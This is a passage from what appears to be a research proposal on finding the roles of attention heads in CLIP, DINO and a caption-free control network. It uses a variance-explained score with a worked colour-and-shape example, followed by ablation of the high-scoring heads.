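- CLIP, which matches each image with its caption.
- DINO, which matches crops of an image and receives no text.
- A network with CLIP's loss that has to match each image with another crop of itself instead of a caption.

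The last network is needed because CLIP and DINO differ in their loss as well as in whether they use captions. If it lacks a role that CLIP has, the captions are the likely source of that role. Training all three again on images without visible text would separate the two possible sources of a letters head. Each network also needs several training runs from different random starting weights to show how much the roles vary by chance.

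The method for finding roles must not depend on CLIP's text network. One option is to make images in which colour, shape, number, letters and background vary independently, and measure how much of a head's variation each property explains:

$$R = \frac{\sum_v n_v \lVert \bar c_v - \bar c \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert c(x) - \bar c \rVert^2}$$

Here $c(x)$ is the head's output for image $x$, $\bar c$ is its average over all images, and $\bar c_v$ is its average over the $n_v$ images with value $v$, such as all the red ones. Suppose a head gives the outputs 3, 2, −2 and −3 for a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. The squared outputs add up to 26. The averages for red and blue are 2.5 and −2.5, so colour accounts for 4 × 2.5² = 25 of the 26, or 96%. The averages for squares and circles are 0.5 and −0.5, so shape accounts for the other 4%. A head with these outputs would count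 as a colour head in any network, including one trained without captions.

Removing the heads with high scores, together if several share a role, would then show whether the network uses them.

Liu and colleagues did much of the required training at size Base, and Fan and colleagues trained matched pairs of networks at much larger sizes. Both studies compare the networks by their outputs and by how well they help a language model answer questions, so neither identifies the roles of heads. Liu and colleagues published their code, so the main remaining task is to analyze the heads.
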